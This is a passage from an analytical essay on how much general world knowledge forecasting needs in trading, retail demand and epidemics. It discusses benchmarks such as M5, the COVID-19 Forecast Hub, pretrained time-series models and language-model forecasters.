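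Minsky's remark that trading is "AGI complete" is most persuasive at these horizons. He gives two reasons: almost anything can change a company's prospects, and competition removes patterns from prices. The second makes markets "anti-inductive", as he and Mannes put it in Signals and Threads' *Wrestling the World into Rows* (2026). A physical effect, by contrast, doesn't disappear when somebody discovers it. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) cites a 2016 study by McLean and Pontiff which found that the returns to predictors fall after publication.

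Any fixed list of inputs will therefore lose value as rivals adopt it, and the next improvement has to come from an input nobody is using yet. A system that kept finding new inputs without human help would need to understand a great deal about how the world works. It would also have to cope when old patterns stop holding. In Young Cho, who helps lead machine learning at Jane Street, says in Signals and Threads' *Finding Signal in the Noise* (2025) that "a financial crisis seems to occur roughly every year". When a pandemic arrives, a researcher who understands why a simple model works can adjust its coefficients by hand. A large neural network is hard to adjust by hand, and past data contain few comparable events for it to learn the adjustment from.

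That is a strong argument that a trading firm needs broad knowledge, but a much weaker one that the forecaster does, because the firm can keep most of that knowledge elsewhere.

Mannes, who has worked on data about shoppers, thinks the famous photographs of Walmart's car parks are a poor guide to its sales, partly because a fifth of Walmart's shopping is online. Card transactions measure spending more directly, but a panel of credit-union members may not resemble the country, and its total spending can rise just because more people joined. People have to understand these problems to correct the figures, but the forecaster may then receive only a column of estimated sales, with no information about credit unions.

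Jane Street hired its first data engineer in 2023 and now has more than twenty. So far the broad knowledge is largely held by these people and the traders they work with, but some of it is moving into software. The firm already uses language models to extract data from text, and Cho hopes to combine text, images and market data in its price predictions. An assessor who inspects only the final model could miss a general model that prepares its inputs.

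### Borrowing the market's knowledge

According to the efficient-market hypothesis, prices already reflect the available information. Anyone with good news about a company can profit by buying its shares, and the buying pushes the price up until trading on the news is no longer profitable. Let Y be tomorrow's return, X today's price and past prices, and Z all other public information. In an efficient market, the conditional mutual information I(Y; Z | X) is close to zero, apart from whatever extra return investors demand for bearing risk.

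This is awkward for the strong claim. If we judge accuracy against the best forecast anyone can make, predicting that a large company's share price tomorrow will be about the same as today's comes very close, and a child could make that forecast. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin, 2026) notes that published models typically explain less than 1% of the variance in returns. An R² of 1% corresponds to about 0.007 bits per forecast, about a seventieth of the half bit that weather data added in the earlier illustration. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* cites Richard Roll's 1988 finding that, even in hindsight, market movements, industry movements and public news together explain only a small part of individual share returns.

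But efficiency also supports the marginal claim. Since the price reflects what is widely known, the remaining gains go to people who have information the price lacks or who interpret public information better than other traders. The price is only worth consulting if people keep doing this work. Minsky describes markets as a system that rewards people for learning about the world but forces them to reveal some of what they learn when they trade.

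Forecasters in other fields can use market prices at almost no cost. A system that predicts petrol sales can take the price of crude oil as an input without modelling wars, pipelines or producers' meetings. Its forecasts would respond to a war in the Gulf within minutes, even though nothing in the system represents wars. An assessor therefore can't infer that a forecaster has broad knowledge just because it responds sensibly to world events.

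A borrowed price omits a lot of information, though, including why it changed. Oil prices may rise because a war has cut supply, in which case people drive less, or because the economy is booming, in which case they may drive more. A borrowed price can also mislead when it matters most. After crude oil settled below zero in April 2020, Mannes was unsure whether a model of oil companies' shares should use that price.

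### When prediction is too much work

Even complete information might not be enough to forecast a market. *Towards Understanding the Predictability of Stock Markets* (Aspnes, Fischer and colleagues, 2010) studies an artificial market with one stock, in which each trader picks a strategy at random at the start and keeps it. A strategy is a rule for buying, selling or doing nothing each day, based on past prices. In the simpler version, the price rises by a fixed amount if buyers outnumber sellers and falls by the same amount if sellers outnumber buyers. The forecaster knows all the strategies and the price history, but not how many traders use each strategy.

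Each day's price move gives a clue about how many traders follow each strategy. If strategy A says buy, strategy B says sell and the price rises, then A has more followers than B. The next time A and B disagree in the same way, the price will rise again.

With a few strategies and a very large number of traders, the distribution of possible ways to divide the traders among the strategies approaches a bell curve, and each clue from the price history rules out some of those divisions. Aspnes and colleagues proved that an algorithm can then estimate the chance of a price rise to any desired accuracy in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the price history.

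When every trader may have a different strategy, the clues to the market's next move can depend on one another like the gates of a computer circuit. Predicting that move is then at least as hard as any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. No polynomial-time algorithm can do it in every case unless P equals NP, which is an open question. This holds even if the forecaster only has to distinguish a more than two-thirds chance of a rise from a less than one-third chance.

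The hard version contains no earnings, wars or central banks, so a model of the wider world would not make the calculation easier. Such a market could be predictable in principle and still look random to every practical forecaster, with or without a model of the wider world. But the proof concerns the worst case and doesn't show that real markets are this hard to predict. Real traders also imitate one another, which moves a market towards the easy case.

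### Tests of pretrained time-series models

Finance is a good test of the practical claim because a model pretrained on many kinds of time series has to compete with specialised methods that people have refined for decades.

Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin compared pretrained models, including TimesFM-2.5, Moirai-2.0 and Chronos-2, with five kinds of neural network trained from scratch. The models forecast the returns of Apple, Amazon, Google, JPMorgan and Meta up to 20 business days ahead. Returns were calculated in two ways for each company, and a pretrained model was the most accurate in eight of the ten resulting comparisons. But the improvements over always predicting a return of zero were on the order of 0.1%. Only two of these pretrained models, Chronos on Amazon and Moirai-2.0 on Google, beat that baseline by a statistically significant margin. Each network trained from scratch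 learned from only one share's history, so a pretrained model could be more accurate without having learned anything specific to finance.

Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, ran a far larger test, with daily returns from 94 countries and regions over 34 years. The strongest conventional model they tested was CatBoost, which combines many small decision trees. Each model had the previous 512 trading days as input. The researchers used each model's forecasts for American shares to build a portfolio, rebalanced daily, that bought the shares with the highest forecast returns and bet against those with the lowest. The Sharpe ratio in the table is the portfolio's average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the portfolio's volatility.

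| Model | Annual return before costs | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost, trained on financial data | 47% | 6.39 |
| Chronos as released, trained on many fields | 20% | 2.92 |
| Chronos as released, then trained further on financial data | about 0% | 0.07 at best |
| Chronos trained from scratch on financial data | 37% | 5.42 |

With only five days of input, the released version of Chronos performed very poorly, with an R² of −47%. These results count against the practical claim, since the general model did worse than a conventional method even after further training.

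CatBoost's R² was slightly below zero. It still made money because a portfolio can profit if the model ranks shares correctly a little more often than chance, across a great many shares every day. Trading costs greatly reduce these returns, and with costs of 0.4%, every model in the cost tests had a negative Sharpe ratio.

Wider data did help in one case. A version of TimesFM trained on returns from around the world and on company characteristics reached a Sharpe ratio of 7.62, above CatBoost's. However, adding artificial series, which contain no facts about companies, brought comparable gains. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from having more data and more varied patterns, which weakens the result as support for the marginal claim.

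### Language models that read the news

A language model can use information that price histories don't contain, and early results looked very strong. *Sentiment trading with large language models* (Kirtac and Germano, 2024) applied several models to 965,375 American financial news articles from 2010 to 2023. The best, OPT, predicted returns with 74.4% accuracy, and a strategy based on it gained 355% in two years after modest trading costs. *ChatGPT and Deepseek* (2025) reports much weaker results for the whole American market. Forecasts based on ChatGPT's analysis of the news had an R² of 1.17% from 2006 to 2022, and trading on them gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.51, compared with 0.30 for the market.

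Both tests cover years before the models existed, so the models may have learned some of the outcomes in training, as with Enron. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) handles this by comparing a model's results from before its training cutoff with its results from the following year, when it can't have memorised the outcomes. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* hides the companies' identities, checks how often the model can still identify them, and commits in advance to a test on news published after the models' release.

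Tests designed to avoid the problem have mostly given less impressive results. In *StockBench* (2025), models received daily prices, company accounts and news, and most struggled to beat buying and holding the shares. Results were more encouraging in *When Agents Trade* (2025), where some agents made money in live trading and often beat buy-and-hold, though none was consistently best across assets.

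An investor can beat an index in a rising market just by taking more risk. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) separates beta, the part of a return that comes from exposure to the market as a whole, from alpha, the part that remains. Some agents beat an index fund, but no run had a statistically significant alpha. Shares with bad headlines went on to do better than the index fund, so selling on bad news would have hurt an agent's returns. The benchmark covered 56 of the largest American companies, which many analysts follow closely. News may be more useful for trading shares in small companies, whose prices respond more slowly.

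The best recent result for a general system comes from Market Pulse, a finance-only contest on the forecasting website Metaculus. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a bot from the start-up Preseen beat every human entrant. Such bots usually forecast with language models, so the winner was probably a general system answering only finance questions. Luck matters a lot in these contests. Preseen's bot came third in Metaculus's general tournament that spring and was around fortieth partway through the summer one. Beating a market price is also harder than beating people. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that no entrant in the ForecastBench benchmark had clearly beaten market prices by August 2026.

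### What a profit is evidence of

Founders report better results than the benchmarks show. One told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market for bets on future events. The start-up FutureSearch claims to have beaten the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on the market's direction. These are the companies' own accounts, and luck could explain the stock-market result. The Kalshi founder said he couldn't repeat his result because his AI had already taken the easy profits and similar bots were now competing for the rest. If his account is true, it suggests that the AI succeeded by checking hundreds of markets faster than anyone else, which takes diligence more than a deep understanding of the world.

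Capital Gains' *Why It's Hard to Solve the Market* explains that a trading signal usually exists because another trader is making a mistake. Suppose a fund carelessly sells a large holding in equal orders at equal intervals, pushing the price down by 1%. A program that recognises the pattern can buy when the price is down by 0.5% and sell after it recovers. The program needs a model of that one seller, but not of the company whose shares it is buying. Once enough programs do this, the dip and the profit nearly disappear.

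Profit can also come from knowing who is trading. Cho gives the example of a pension fund making a large, routine adjustment to its holdings. On an anonymous exchange, a dealer who sees the fund's orders will trade cautiously because the other side may have private information. If the fund telephones first, the dealer can offer a better price and still expect to make money. The dealer benefits from learning about one customer, without learning anything new about the economy.

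An assessor therefore can't infer from a trading system's profits that it contains a world model, or from its losses that it lacks one. A system with excellent general knowledge will still lose money after trading costs if prices already reflect what it has learned. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) found in 50 days of live trading that language models with high scores on general tests didn't necessarily earn better returns, and that success in one market didn't carry over to another.

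## Demand and logistics

Retail forecasters usually predict how many units of one product a single shop or warehouse will sell in a day or a week. Logistics firms forecast related quantities, such as how long a parcel will take to arrive or how much freight will move along a route. Unlike patterns in share prices, which fade once enough traders exploit them, retail patterns such as summer demand for sunscreen persist however many shops plan for them, so forecasters can use them for years.

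Sales records understate demand when a shop runs out of stock. If strawberries sell out by noon, the records show no sales that afternoon, and a model fitted to those zeros will underestimate demand. *FreshRetailNet-50K* (2025), a data set on fresh food, labels stockout periods so that forecasters can first estimate what customers would have bought.

### Habit, price and chance

Most of the predictable variation in sales comes from a product's usual sales level, its trend, the season, the day of the week, its price and holidays. Households have many reasons for what they buy, but their habits repeat, so a forecaster can find the patterns in past sales without knowing the reasons. The shop sets its own prices, and holiday dates are known in advance. A forecaster therefore needs very little information about the wider world to account for these factors.

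Much of the rest is chance, especially for one product in one shop. If customers buy independently of one another at a steady average rate, then

typical random variation / average sales = 1 / √(average sales)

A shop that averages four jars of honey a day will typically sell about two more or fewer on a given day, a variation of 50%. For a chain that averages 40,000 jars a day, the variation is about 200 jars, or 0.5%. Real sales vary more, because one customer may buy thirty jars.

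### The M5 competition

The best-known public test of retail forecasting used past sales from Walmart. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M5 Accuracy competition*, report that 5,507 teams forecast 28 days of sales for 3,049 products in ten American shops, using more than five years of daily history. Adding up the sales by product, department, shop and state produced 42,840 series in all. The organisers also supplied prices, a calendar of holidays and of sporting and religious events, and the days on which each state's shops accepted food-assistance benefits, but no weather, news or economic statistics.

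The winner was YeonJun Im, an undergraduate with little forecasting experience. He used LightGBM, which, like CatBoost, combines many small decision trees. He trained 220 models and averaged six of them for each forecast. The benchmark in the table uses exponential smoothing to forecast each product in each shop separately, then adds up the forecasts. It was the most accurate overall of the organisers' 24 benchmarks. Each score is the typical forecast error divided by the typical day-to-day change in past sales, so lower is better.

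| Sales added up by | Benchmark | Winner | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.426 | 0.199 | 53% |
| State | 0.514 | 0.310 | 40% |
| Shop | 0.580 | 0.400 | 31% |
| Category | 0.478 | 0.277 | 42% |
| Department | 0.557 | 0.365 | 34% |
| State and category | 0.577 | 0.390 | 32% |
| State and department | 0.654 | 0.474 | 28% |
| Shop and category | 0.643 | 0.480 | 25% |
| Shop and department | 0.728 | 0.573 | 21% |
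| Product | 1.012 | 0.966 | 5% |
| Product and state | 0.969 | 0.929 | 4% |
| Product and shop | 0.915 | 0.884 | 3% |

The winner's average error was 22.4% below the benchmark's, and only 415 teams beat the benchmark overall. The winner's advantage nearly disappears for individual products, where chance matters most. Fildes, Kolassa and Ma calculated in *Post-script* that the winner beat the benchmark on only 58.5% of the series that each track one product in one shop.

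Comparing two other benchmarks serves as an ablation test, which measures how much worse a forecast gets when an input is removed. Both applied exponential smoothing to total sales and then divided the result among the products, but one also used outside data on how many states were accepting food benefits that day and whether there was a special event. The added data reduced the error for total sales by 25.5% but very slightly increased it for forecasts of one product in one shop. The weekly cycle mattered more for total sales, where repeating the figure from the same weekday a week earlier gave 72% less error than repeating the last day's figure.

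So the outside information improved the forecasts, as the marginal claim predicts, but two columns copied from a calendar are far less than a model of the world.

### What cross-learning shares

Essentially all of the top 50 teams used cross-learning, which means fitting one model to many series instead of a separate model to each. If a shop has never discounted a certain brand of pasta, that brand's history contains no evidence about what a price cut would do, but a model fitted to thousands of products can estimate the effect from other brands. Cross-learning also gives the model many more observations, so by the 1/n rule weaker influences become worth including.

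Sales series for different products share typical responses, such as the effect of a 20% discount, a Saturday or the week before Christmas, but each product's level still comes from its own recent sales. Fildes and colleagues cite a 2021 comparison in which machine-learning models did worse than a simple regression when fitted to one series at a time, but better on average when fitted to many.

The gains from sharing data seem to level off quickly. *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* (Iyer and Dabbeeru, 2026) compared forecasters on nine data sets from four retailers. Training on the other data sets as well, including those from other retailers, improved neither of the paper's two main models by more than 0.003.

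One of those models was LightGBM. The other, which Iyer and Dabbeeru call a world model, keeps an internal state for one product in one shop and carries it forward under the planned prices and promotions. Its error rose by at most 0.040 on products held out of training, while LightGBM's rose by up to 0.311. LightGBM had relied too much on product labels, and without them its error rose by at most 0.061. The name "world model" is fair, since a planner can use the model to compare price plans, but it represents only one product in one shop. An assessor who finds a world model inside a forecaster therefore still has to check what that model represents.

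### What large retailers run now

JD.com, a Chinese retailer, has a system that produces more than a hundred million forecasts a day. *TimeHF 2.0* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a new forecaster, which ran alongside JD's original deep-learning system on 200,000 products from January to September 2026. The new forecaster's inputs include sales in other regions, promotion schedules, weather forecasts and past page views. Staff can also describe their plans in ordinary language, for example that demand should build before a campaign and ease afterwards. A small language model converts these notes into a form the forecaster can use.

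For regional warehouses, daily accuracy was 19.44% higher than the original system's, where accuracy means one minus the sum of absolute errors divided by total sales. The ablation tests gave these results:

| Version | Gain in daily accuracy | Gain in accuracy over planning periods |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 19.44% | 18.99% |
| Without promotions, weather and page views | 17.34% | 16.03% |
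| Without sales in other regions | 17.88% | 16.96% |
| Without written notes | 18.02% | 17.65% |

Every input improved the forecasts, but the system kept about nine-tenths of its daily gain without promotions, weather and page views. Han and colleagues removed those three together, so the test does not isolate the effect of weather. They also raised the planning-period gain from 17.34% to 18.99% without adding information, by changing the form of the output and how training penalised errors. This improvement was larger than the one from adding the written notes, which counts against the marginal claim.

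Other retailers' figures are harder to interpret. Amazon reports a 10% improvement in long-term national forecasts for deal events, but it introduced a new model and new inputs at the same time. Decathlon's large gains at 12 weeks came before it added price or weather data.

### What reading the news could save

This example uses invented figures to show how forecast error divides up. A shop tracks one product for 100 weeks. In 88 ordinary weeks it sells about 100 units, and the forecast misses by 20 on average. In ten weeks a promotion raises sales to 180, and the forecast misses by 80 without the promotion plan or by 30 with it. In two weeks an outside event, such as a rival's sudden closure, raises sales to 250, and the forecast misses by 150. A system that could interpret the news might halve that last error.

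| | Units sold | Error from sales history alone | Error with promotion plan | Error with plan and news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 ordinary weeks | 8,800 | 1,760 | 1,760 | 1,760 |
| 10 promotion weeks | 1,800 | 800 | 300 | 300 |
| 2 shock weeks | 500 | 300 | 300 | 150 |
| Total | 11,100 | 2,860 (26%) | 2,360 (21%) | 2,210 (20%) |

The retailer's own promotion plan reduces forecast error more than three times as much as the news does. Most of the remaining error is noise that more information would not remove. JD's sales, for instance, include sharp peaks from one-off bulk orders that promotions, page views and weather do not predict.

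Even a small reduction in forecast error can be worthwhile. Bruned and colleagues estimate that cutting Decathlon's 12-week forecast error by one percentage point raises sales by about 0.12%. At that rate, the 1.35-point reduction from using news would bring a chain with $10 billion in annual sales about $16 million more a year, which would easily pay for a language model. The true figure would be lower, because most of the relevant news hasn't happened yet when a planner orders stock 12 weeks ahead.

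The error measure also matters because squared errors, which M5 used, give large misses much more weight. If every miss in the example were the average size for its kind of week, the two shock weeks would contribute more squared error than all 88 ordinary weeks. A retailer that mainly fears empty shelves in a crisis therefore has more reason to want a broad forecaster than a retailer that cares about average accuracy does.

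### The shock of 2020

M5 ran from March to June 2020, and its teams forecast Walmart's sales for the early summer of 2016. During the competition, the pandemic disrupted the program Walmart used to decide how many nappies and garden hoses to stock, according to The Verge's *The algorithms big companies use to manage their supply chains don't work* (2020).

Several of the usual patterns failed at once. Fildes and colleagues describe zero sales that did not reflect demand, because shops had closed or panic buying had emptied their shelves. Promotions on staples such as olive oil had enormous effects, probably because people were hoarding. Demand changed abruptly even for jigsaw puzzles and cat litter boxes, and shops near offices and stations lost their commuters.

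Nobody seems to have properly measured how long forecasters took to adapt to the pandemic. In its first phase, planners' judgement replaced the models for many products. NRF's *The pandemic's impact on the Walmart shopper* quotes a Walmart executive who saw demand for products change almost weekly during 2020. Fildes and colleagues were still describing chaotic waves of change in September 2021, and found no published study of the effects on forecasting at an individual retailer.

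One remedy was to update forecasts faster. ReFED's *Forecasting* (2020) records that a panel of food-industry planners advised, "think last week, not last year". Forecasters could also give recent data more weight and mark the most unusual weeks so that models did not learn from them. Modern neural networks can adjust to recent sales without retraining, but *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* points out that this does not by itself describe how the underlying process is changing. It suggests adding methods that detect breaks and update the model.

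Others recommended using a wider range of information. The consultancy Bain suggested adding online searches, phone-location data and social media posts. Chase (2020), in *Rapid Demand Response Forecasting Techniques are Helping Companies Adapt During Covid 19*, reports that an online grocer got its best results by combining external data with product attributes and past demand, though this does not show how much each contributed. Fildes and colleagues had seen no convincing evidence for using search data, but they mention company evidence for using COVID case counts. In *A Novel Deep Learning Model for Hotel Demand and Revenue Prediction* (2022), orders closing businesses had a larger negative effect on hotels than case counts or people's movements did.

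A hotel forecaster in 2020 therefore needed one more column of data, showing whether the government had closed businesses. Somebody had to think of adding it, as with the oil tanks at Cushing, and in March 2020 that took a broad understanding that planners had and the models lacked. Updating the models helped once there were a few weeks of new data. Neither remedy restored the old precision at first. David Simchi-Levi of MIT told The Verge that the adjusted models would not give "the accuracy that we've seen before".

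Later trade disruptions show that updating on recent data can be too slow or even harmful. From late 2023, attacks in the Red Sea led many container ships to sail around southern Africa, adding more than a week to voyages between Asia and Europe. If a forecaster learned arrival times only from completed voyages, it would have had to wait weeks for the first late ships, while one that received each ship's planned route could have adjusted immediately. In early 2025, American importers rushed goods into the country ahead of new tariffs. A forecaster that gave extra weight to recent weeks would have predicted continued high imports just before they fell.

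### Which claims the retail record supports

Evidence from ordinary conditions counts against the strong claim that accurate forecasting in one field requires a model of the whole world. Only the language model in JD's forecaster is likely to contain much general knowledge, and removing the written notes and the components that use them lowered daily accuracy by about 1.2%. The claim is more plausible for a forecaster that must stay accurate through a crisis without human help, but no retailer has shown that it has such a forecaster, whether its knowledge is broad or narrow.

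A few kinds of added information improve demand forecasts, mainly promotions, prices, holidays and sales elsewhere in the same business. There is little evidence that wider knowledge helps further, and better methods can also improve forecasts.

The evidence on the practical claim is divided. Decathlon's pretrained model costs about three cents in computing for each weekly run, but other pretrained models do better on roughly 40% of its products. Iyer and Dabbeeru included three pretrained models in their comparison, but averaging two models trained on the retailers' own data gave the lowest error in 22 of 27 cases. Starting from a general model probably suits a company that wants forecasts in a new region within a few months better than it suits JD, which trained its model on its own vast sales records.

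All the inputs to JD's forecaster concern retail, but it contains a language model with 0.8 billion parameters. A retailer that wants to call such a system narrow could offer a version without the language model, and the ablation test gives a reasonable estimate of how much that would reduce accuracy.

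## Epidemics

A new epidemic has no earlier seasons to base a forecast on, unlike retail sales, which mostly repeat from year to year. Cases can double every few days for a month and then fall for reasons that do not show in the case counts. Narrow forecasters should therefore be most likely to fail on epidemics.

### Two ways to forecast an epidemic

A mechanistic model starts from how infection spreads. The simplest, the SIR model, divides a population of N people into S who are susceptible, I who are infectious, and R who have recovered and are immune. Three equations give the daily rates of change:

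- dS/dt = −βSI/N
- dI/dt = βSI/N − γI
- dR/dt = γI

Each infectious person has β contacts a day close enough to pass on the disease, and a share S/N of those contacts are with susceptible people. Multiplying by I gives the number of new infections a day, βSI/N. The term γI is the number of people who recover each day, so an infection lasts 1/γ days on average. The ratio β/γ, known as R₀, is the number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible.

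Suppose β is 0.3 and γ is 0.1. Infections at first grow by about 20% a day. They peak when only a third of the population is still susceptible, because each case then infects just one other person. The model therefore predicts a turning point without any outside information. But a disease with β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2 also grows by about 20% a day at first, and it peaks when half the population is still susceptible. A forecaster can't tell the two diseases apart from early case counts and needs to know how long people stay infectious, which doctors can measure.

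A statistical model predicts case counts from patterns in earlier counts, without representing transmission. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2024) write in *Advancing Real-time Pandemic Forecasting Using Large Language Models* that statistical models are usually used for short-term forecasts because they adapt quickly to the latest trend, while mechanistic models are used for long-term projections because a modeller can build in assumptions, such as a school closure.

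### How the rest of the world gets in

The SIR equations treat β as fixed, but much of what happens in an epidemic changes β or moves people between the groups:

- People who stay at home, or governments that close schools, lower β.
- Vaccination moves people from S to R without an infection.
- A new variant can raise β. If it evades immunity, it also moves people from R back to S.

Incomplete reporting also makes epidemics hard to forecast. *Pre-training Epidemic Time Series Forecasters with Compartmental Prototypes* (2025) points out that surveillance data include only reported infections, not susceptibility or immunity. Suppose a town of 100,000 people has reported 3,000 cases. If doctors record half of all infections, 6% of the town has had the disease and the epidemic has barely begun. If they record one in twenty, 60% has had it and the peak may be close.

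All of this matters more in longer-range forecasts. Most people who will die next week have already caught the disease, so next week's deaths depend little on what anyone does now. Deaths in eight weeks will come largely from infections that haven't happened yet. Errors in the growth rate also compound. If a forecaster expects cases to grow by 30% a week and they grow by 20%, the forecast is 8% too high after one week, 38% after four and 90% after eight. People can also respond to a forecast by changing the behaviour it predicted.

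### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

In April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts began collecting forecasts from anyone willing to submit them each week. By May 2022 their COVID-19 Forecast Hub held over 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 of these models on their forecasts of weekly deaths from April 2020 to October 2021. Its main measure, the weighted interval score (WIS), adds the width of a forecast's intervals to penalties for outcomes outside them, so lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance that deaths will fall between 40 and 60, and 30 people die, that interval scores 20 for its width plus 40 for the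 miss.

The naive baseline predicted that weekly deaths would stay at the latest week's number, with a spread based on past weekly changes. Only 18 of the 28 models beat it. The hub's ensemble, which took the median of all submitted forecasts for most of the period, did best, with 39% less error than the baseline. The best single model had 37% less.

The error was about 76% higher four weeks ahead than one week ahead. For the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, the error at 20 weeks was about three to four times the one-week error. But the baseline also got worse with distance. Eleven models beat it at one week, when last week's figure is hard to improve on, and 19 beat it at four weeks.

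The models did badly at turning points. They generally predicted too few deaths while a wave was rising and too many while it was falling. During some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the actual count less than 80% of the time.

Nine models used data on people's movements and ten used demographic data, but three of the seven best individual models used only counts of cases, hospitalisations and deaths. This is only weak evidence against the marginal claim, because the models differed in many other ways and the hub ran no ablation tests. Cramer and colleagues cite other research in which adding real-time data produced small but measurable gains.

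### A forecaster that knows only contagion

In *Mantis*, Dudley, Magdaleno and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network entirely on simulated outbreaks, using more than 400 million simulated days. Their simulator adds seasons, waning immunity, superspreading events and under-reporting to equations like those of the SIR model. It covers diseases that spread from person to person, through carriers such as mosquitoes, or through the environment.

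Mantis's average error on COVID-19 deaths by state early in the pandemic was 35% below the naive baseline's, and the hub ensemble's was 34% below. The ensemble had a slightly better weighted interval score. Mantis also came first or second on influenza, dengue, smallpox, scarlet fever and hepatitis B. When Dudley and colleagues trained the same network only on real COVID-19 data, retraining it as more data arrived, its error was 262% higher.

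These results are good evidence against the strong claim. A system with no information about governments, vaccines or the news matched an ensemble of dozens of expert teams' models. The comparison somewhat overstates the system's ability, though, because its designers built the simulator after the pandemic and included COVID-like outbreaks. The simulations also have to be varied. In *Deep Learning for Disease Outbreak Prediction* (2025), features that a network had learned from one kind of simulated outbreak explained another kind only 5% better than chance.

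Mantis still benefited from outside information. Adding hospital admissions to past deaths improved its COVID-19 forecasts at every horizon from two to eight weeks, and related data helped most at the longer horizons. Without such data, it predicted a 2004 dengue surge in the Brazilian state of Alagoas at about the right height but 18 weeks too early. Public health agencies in several countries now use Mantis, according to *Reservoir* (2026). In *EpiCastBench* (2026), general pretrained time-series models with no special training in contagion also outperform most alternatives on epidemic data.

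### Forecasters that read about policy and variants

Du and colleagues built PandemicLLM, a much broader model, from Meta's Llama 2 language model. For each American state and week, it receives about 300 words on the population, health care, politics, vaccination, recent hospitalisations, government restrictions and current variants. It predicts whether hospitalisations will fall substantially or moderately, stay stable, or rise moderately or substantially.

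Over 16 weeks from September 2022, the largest version predicted the right category 57% of the time one week ahead and 49% three weeks ahead. The best of the simpler methods scored 47% and 38%. Those methods had no policy or variant information, so the comparison can't show how much of the higher accuracy came from that information and how much from the language model.

A second test comes closer to doing so. In late October 2022 the CDC published a description of a new variant, BQ.1. Du and colleagues added its main points to the text, along with estimates of how common each variant was. For the middle-sized version, this information reduced a weighted measure of error in three-week forecasts by 28%, without retraining. That supports the marginal claim, though only for one wave. A small statistical model could also have used the variant's share of cases, but someone would first have had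 to turn the description of its infectiousness into a number.

Epidemic forecasters also cannot rely on a market price to reflect such news, as petrol forecasters can with the price of crude oil. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) reports that prediction markets forecast infectious disease less accurately than very simple methods do.

A language model can also improve by learning from its own mistakes. In *EpiEvolve*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave a model a record of its earlier COVID-19 forecasts and their outcomes. Its accuracy rose from 56% to 63%, and after a new variant changed the pattern, it recovered in two weeks instead of five. The hub ensemble scored 33% on the same categories, but its contributors had forecast counts rather than categories.

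### Forecasting programs written by AI

In more recent seasons, a general model has produced good forecasts by writing the programs that make them. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes ERA, a Google system in which a language model writes a forecasting program, tests it on past data and keeps rewriting the promising versions.

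For COVID-19 hospitalisations in the 2024–25 season, ERA's programs had an average WIS of 26, compared with 29 for the hub ensemble. Google ran this test afterwards, using data as of May 2025, which may have included corrections that the hub's teams lacked when they made their forecasts.

ERA also rewrote eight of the hub's models from short public descriptions, and six beat the originals. The other two lacked outside data that the original teams had used. Aygün and colleagues then had ERA combine pairs of methods, and ten of these hybrids beat the hub ensemble over a three-week test. The two most common components were a model based on historical averages for the time of year and an autoregression on recent counts. Much of the improvement therefore came from better use of ordinary data, which counts against the marginal claim.

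### When more capable models forecast worse

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested how language models forecast quantities whose growth accelerates and may then suddenly stop. It compared 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, and ranked them on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Stronger models have come out since.

The test used 50 epidemics simulated with the SIR equations, in populations of 100,000 to a million. In each one, a public-health intervention cut transmission by 30% to 70% at some point between day 70 and day 149. The language models received 60 days of rising case counts, without any label, and had to forecast up to 210 days ahead. The control series grew in a straight line before a similar drop.

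The real data were weekly measles cases in American states from 1928 to 1962, before the vaccine. Merrill and colleagues used every season with adequate records and at least 50 cases in its peak week, which gave 1,339 series. Each model used the first 12 weeks of counts from a season to forecast up to 20 weeks ahead.

For each forecast, a model gave five figures, from one that it thought the outcome had a 10% chance of falling below to one with a 90% chance. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) works out the Brier score at every possible threshold and adds up the results:

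CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most z, y is the actual outcome, and the bracketed term is 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. Suppose two forecasters each give a 90% chance of 100 cases. One gives the remaining 10% to 10,000 cases and the other to 1,000,000. If 100 cases occur, both get a Brier score of 0.01 on whether there would be more than 1,000, but the first gets a CRPS of 99 and the second 9,999.

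The table gives the rank correlation between a model's capability and its accuracy, measured by CRPS. A value of +1 would mean that more capable models were always more accurate, and −1 that they were always less accurate.

| Series | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth, then a drop | +0.61 |
| Measles, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| Measles, 16 weeks ahead | −0.42 |
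| Measles, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| COVID-19 in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| Recent influenza seasons | +0.14 (not significant) |

More capable models were better at detecting exponential growth and extrapolated it further. Their low estimates hardly changed, but their high estimates rose with the curve and ended far above the outcome once growth stopped. Influenza rises less steeply, which probably explains why forecasts of it did not show this effect.

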